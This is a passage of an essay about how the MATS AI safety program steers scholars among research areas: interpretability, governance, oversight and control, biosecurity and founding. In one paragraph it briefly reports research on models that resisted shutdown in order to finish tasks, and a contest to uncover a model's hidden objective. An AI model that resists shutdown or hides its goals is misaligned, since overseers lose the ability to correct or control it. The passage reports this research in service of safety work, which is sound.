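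### The changed case for interpretability

The best evidence on interpretability's importance comes from Nanda, who has strong reasons to defend it. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability would not deliver a full understanding of what AI models are thinking. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious vision of the area is "probably dead". Nanda now saw interpretability as one useful safeguard among several.

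Some of the reasons came from experiments. Nanda's team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into separate, meaningful features. The autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which look for a pattern of activity associated with a known concept. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan investigated why some models resisted being shut down. He found from their written reasoning, without needing interpretability tools, that they were trying to finish the task. Sparse autoencoders had successes too. In a contest at Anthropic to find a model's hidden objective, the teams that used them won.

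Wiblin describes the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". This need not make the area less valuable on average, since, for example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 is worth 5 and a 60% chance of a benefit of 10 is worth 6. But Nanda also thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Understanding an alien mind is an appealing idea, the tutorials are good, and beginners need less computing power than for most machine-learning research. These attractions don't make the work more useful, and they fit Wentworth's account of how an area can attract people. Nanda still wanted more people in AI safety overall and thought some people were much better suited to interpretability than to anything else.

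Some interpretability researchers have not changed direction. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents use simple tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The estimate for reverse engineering is 100 to 200. Nanda's own MATS stream has moved even further from reverse engineering, with its work on models' written reasoning.

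Nanda's revised view makes the criticism of the winter 2023-24 cohort, in which interpretability made up 44% of scholars' research, look stronger. The criticism is weaker for later cohorts, which gave the area much less weight. Nanda's view also offers little support to people who want more theory, because when the ambitious program disappointed, Nanda turned to simpler experiments on more practical problems, which is almost the opposite of what Wentworth recommends.

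## Should a training program steer people away from crowded areas?

In 2024 MATS decided to steer people away from crowded areas. That May, Rocket and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" in the winter 2023-24 cohort, though it was still popular with would-be scholars and mentors. They promised fewer mentors in that area and more work on evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

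The winter 2024-25 cohort is the best test of that promise because MATS published how many people applied to mentor in each track and how many it accepted.

| Track, winter 2024-25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
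| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |

Mentor applicants in interpretability were less than half as likely to be accepted as those in oversight and control. Of the 24 interpretability applicants, 7 became mentors, which is three or four fewer than if they had been accepted at the overall rate of 44%.

The seven mentors who got in then had more scholars each than mentors in any other track, about twice as many as governance mentors, which partly offset the cut.

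Evaluations and oversight/control together made up 37% of the applicants and 53% of the scholars, a shift MATS had promised. Interpretability fell from 28% to 23%, but governance and agency fell proportionally more, from 17% to 10% and from 17% to 13%. So MATS moved places away from one popular area and towards two that it favored, but not generally towards small areas.

The figures fit MATS's account that the cut was deliberate, but they also fit other explanations. The advisors may have thought the interpretability applicants were weaker, which is plausible if a popular area attracts more inexperienced mentors. They may have marked down good applicants because they thought the area already had enough people. Or MATS staff may have passed over interpretability when choosing among applicants with middling ratings, where they were trying to make the research more diverse. MATS has not published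 ratings by track, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart. Hostility to the area is not an obvious explanation, since half of the advisors worked on interpretability themselves.

The number of scholars per mentor is just as ambiguous, since it depended partly on how many each mentor would take, and a governance mentor with one scholar may have wanted only one.

### The proposal for more governance

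Akash, the commenter who had questioned scholars' interest in frontier labs, wanted MATS to steer people much more strongly. He would have added many more mentors in governance and technical governance to bring MATS closer to the mix at ERA, another AI safety fellowship, where two-thirds of fellows were going to work on those subjects. He admitted that working in AI policy might bias him.

His main argument, which he had also made to Nanda, was that MATS itself shapes what its scholars want. He also thought that people not only want to work at labs because they like the research there, but also take up that research because they want to work at labs.

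So the current mix isn't neutral. Accepting mentors in proportion to applications wouldn't be neutral either, because some MATS alumni become mentors, so earlier cohorts influence who applies later. But this only shows that MATS is responsible for its mix. Whether governance should have 10% of the places or two-thirds depends on how valuable governance work is.

Kidd replied that MATS had tried to find governance mentors and mostly failed. Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, two governance researchers it supported in winter 2022-23, chose not to keep any scholars after the training phase. Few of the researchers it approached for later cohorts were interested, although Akash had recommended some of them. Kidd thought other fellowships were already using much of the available talent. Some governance researchers might also have been wary of a program with "alignment" in its name and close ties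 to the rationalist community in Berkeley.

That reply was strong in spring 2024 but soon weakened. Fifteen governance researchers applied to mentor in winter 2024-25, and MATS accepted six. In January 2026, Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution a different explanation. He said the mentor selection committee had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, although many of its members worked on governance. He suggested that governance research is harder to do well because it is harder to see how the results could be used. Since larger governance programs already existed, MATS had never felt the need to give the area more weight than the committee did.

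Kidd also argued that the areas depend on each other. Evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior give policymakers something concrete to act on, and companies are more likely to adopt safety measures if technical research has made them cheap. On this view, the 10% for governance leaves out a lot of work that helps governance. This is probably true, but it is little help in choosing the right mix, because people in almost any area can say their work helps the others.

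The point about other programs is more useful, because crowding depends on the number of people in the whole field, as in the w/n illustration, and not on their share of one cohort. If ERA and several policy fellowships train governance researchers, MATS can reasonably train few of them. But somebody has to check that the other programs are large and good enough, and Akash evidently thought they weren't.

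### Funders and committees

MATS depends on donors, so it can't steer scholars entirely as it likes. In 2026, on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described trying from the beginning to understand how Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, decided what to fund. MATS then built its mentor selection committee from the kind of experts the funder would consult. Coefficient Giving liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

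The host, Jacob Haimes, said this sounded like a red flag, or at least an orange one. Kidd denied that MATS chose its mentors to suit its funding. He said Coefficient Giving had discussed in the early days what kinds of research it wanted to support, but had trusted MATS to decide for at least two and a half years. Kidd thought other funders were pickier because they were looking for gaps Coefficient Giving had left.

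A funder can have an influence without intervening, though. If MATS and its largest funders rely on similar experts, they will probably make similar mistakes, so when one overlooks a neglected area, the other may overlook it too. Kidd responds to this kind of worry by choosing advisors who disagree with each other and adding some mentors for diversity.

Critics have also said that relying on a committee lets MATS avoid responsibility. A commenter named Jeremy on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, both of whom already had a lot of support from PIBBSS, a program that funds more speculative research. He said MATS had also considered feedback from past scholars and the views of committee members who were experts in the same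 field.

Jeremy then apologized for singling out MATS, called it the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered, and said that its staff were happy to defend their research priorities directly. Jeremy still thought that MATS had a duty to set better priorities than the field as a whole, and that "the committee decided" was not a good excuse.

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, said that MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even tried to do the kind of work it teaches. He thought this made it harder for the staff to steer the program. If he is right, Jeremy's demand is hard to meet, since staff who can't judge research well have good reason to defer to people who can, and less reason to trust their own sense of which areas the committee underrates.

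### Should the advisors be anonymous?

MATS at first said how many advisors worked in each field but didn't name them. Habryka objected that readers could learn very little from these totals, because they couldn't decide whether to trust an advisor's judgment just from knowing that the advisor was interested in AI control or had worked at a large lab. He wanted names, which he said would provide "concrete points of accountability".

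MATS replied that it had promised the advisors confidentiality. It compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals and the editors are responsible for the result. Habryka agreed that there was a trade-off, but said that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and, in his opinion, not very successful. He suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public, as another funder did.

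MATS later did roughly that, naming ten of the twelve advisors. The other two asked to stay anonymous. The ten named advisors also advised on the summer 2025 program, for which MATS added and named five more.

The advisors' names show a possible conflict of interest that the totals don't. Nanda, Perez, Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey were all on the first panel and had all been MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves, but they could still have rated people who were competing with them for scholars. The names also suggest that MATS tried to fill gaps in the panel, since the five advisors it added included Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperative AI, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on governance.

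Publishing the names seems to have done MATS little harm, and MATS can still keep the individual ratings private. But readers can't tell from the names alone whether an area did badly because specialists disliked the applicants or because everyone else disliked the area.

### Quotas, extra weight and new tracks

A quota is the bluntest way to steer. It is easy to check from outside, but it can force a program to accept weak mentors. To match ERA's two-thirds share in winter 2024-25, MATS would have needed about 51 governance scholars. Even if it had accepted all 15 governance mentors who applied, each would have had to take three or four scholars, compared with the actual average of 1.3. A small minimum for each area would be much less demanding. Kidd has said that MATS has some "minimum requirements", but not what they are.

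MATS relies more on giving extra weight to neglected areas, and its staff now have a lot of discretion to do this. Kidd told Into AI Safety that about 275 people applied to mentor for summer 2026 and 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS automatically accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. For the half in between, it judged returning mentors on their past ratings. It also listed research agendas that it thought deserved extra weight, added new mentors who worked on them, and filled the remaining places on merit.

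Kidd said that MATS had to reject about 80% of the applicants. If so, it accepted about 55. Only about 27 of them got in automatically, and MATS staff chose the rest from the middle group. These are round numbers from a conversation, and MATS later counted 100 mentors for that summer, presumably including co-mentors and late additions. Still, judging by these numbers, MATS seems to defer to its advisors less than the phrase "chain of trust" implies.

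Giving extra weight to certain agendas has the advantage that applicants still have to be reasonably good, but outsiders can't see how much weight MATS gives or which agendas get it.

Neither method changes what scholars gain from different kinds of work. One mentor in the discussion of Kidd's post wanted scholars to spend their time thinking carefully, but noticed that projects with legible results would help their careers most. The mentor had started choosing people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole program. Adding theory mentors may not produce much deep theory if their scholars still need something to show employers after ten weeks.

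A new track has an effect earlier, at the application stage, because it can attract people who would not otherwise have applied. For autumn 2026, MATS added one track for biosecurity and another for founding and field-building. MATS says it added the biosecurity track because "the threat model has shifted." It says AI models trained on biological data, chatbots that can help with laboratory work, and AI design tools are making dangerous capabilities available sooner than existing defenses can handle. It wants technical projects that could make a real difference within 6 to 12 months.

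This is an argument that biosecurity has become more important, not that other areas are too crowded. Adding a track is also an easier way to steer people, since a growing program can do it without turning away those it used to accept. But the change may be smaller than the new label suggests. Most of the biosecurity streams for winter 2027 are also in the Empirical track, so MATS might have included some of them even without a biosecurity track.

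The alternative is a separate program. Pivotal, which also runs research fellowships, held its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London from August to October 2026. The nine-week program had specialist mentors and accepted applications from people with no background in biology. Applicants to a program like this don't have to compete with interpretability applicants for places or persuade a general panel that their subject matters. But it needs its own staff, money and reputation, and it won't reach people who apply to MATS without having thought about biosecurity.

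Other programs can also undo some of MATS's steering. Kidd gives them the names of good mentors whom MATS rejects, at least a hundred by Kidd's estimate. An interpretability researcher whom MATS turns down may then supervise the same project elsewhere. That is good for the mentor and probably for the field, but it means cutting an area's share at MATS doesn't cut its share of the field by as much.

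### Founders instead of researchers

The founding track steers people towards a different kind of job instead of a different subject. Kidd had argued for this in *AI safety undervalues founders*, while acknowledging a conflict of interest as the founder of an AI safety organization. According to the post, mentor applications were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and scholar applications by 1.8, but the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by only 1.25. Kidd concluded that the field needed more organizations and training programs to absorb the applicants, but discouraged people from starting them by giving researchers most of the status.

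Nanda replied that founding an organization is very hard and that people should generally get some experience in the field first. He said that founders constantly have to make difficult judgments, often without a mentor or clear feedback, and that most attempts to start mechanistic interpretability organizations seemed doomed. Kidd answered that Nanda himself had little experience of mentoring or field-building when MATS first approached him, and that he had been a good bet.

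Habryka also wanted more organizations, but thought Kidd's argument for them was weak because anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large organization that was already hiring. He expected that many young founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which he thought would mostly make things worse. Unlike a normal startup, which fails if nobody wants its product, a safety nonprofit can survive for years by pleasing its funders, so its founders need an unusually good understanding of the problem.

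Another commenter thought that founders should work on what everyone else was neglecting, and not start "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". The commenter thought Kidd's advice to apply to incubators, circulate a pitch and ask for feedback would probably lead founders to already popular ideas. Kidd disagreed, saying that there were only three or four evaluation organizations of a decent size and that doubling the number would do no harm.

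The argument about crowded areas also applies to organizations. More founders would help with a shortage of jobs, but they would correct the research mix only if they chose different subjects from everyone else.

MATS gives much the same reasons for the new track as Kidd gave in the post, saying that there are more promising ideas than people able to lead them and that money is arriving faster than organizations can use it. Scholars on the track spend 12 weeks building and launching something, with weekly guidance from people who have done it before. This guidance partly addresses Nanda's point about the lack of mentors, though 12 weeks of it can't replace years of experience. MATS says the mentors for winter 2027 include Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and Rosie Campbell of Eleos, which works on AI welfare.
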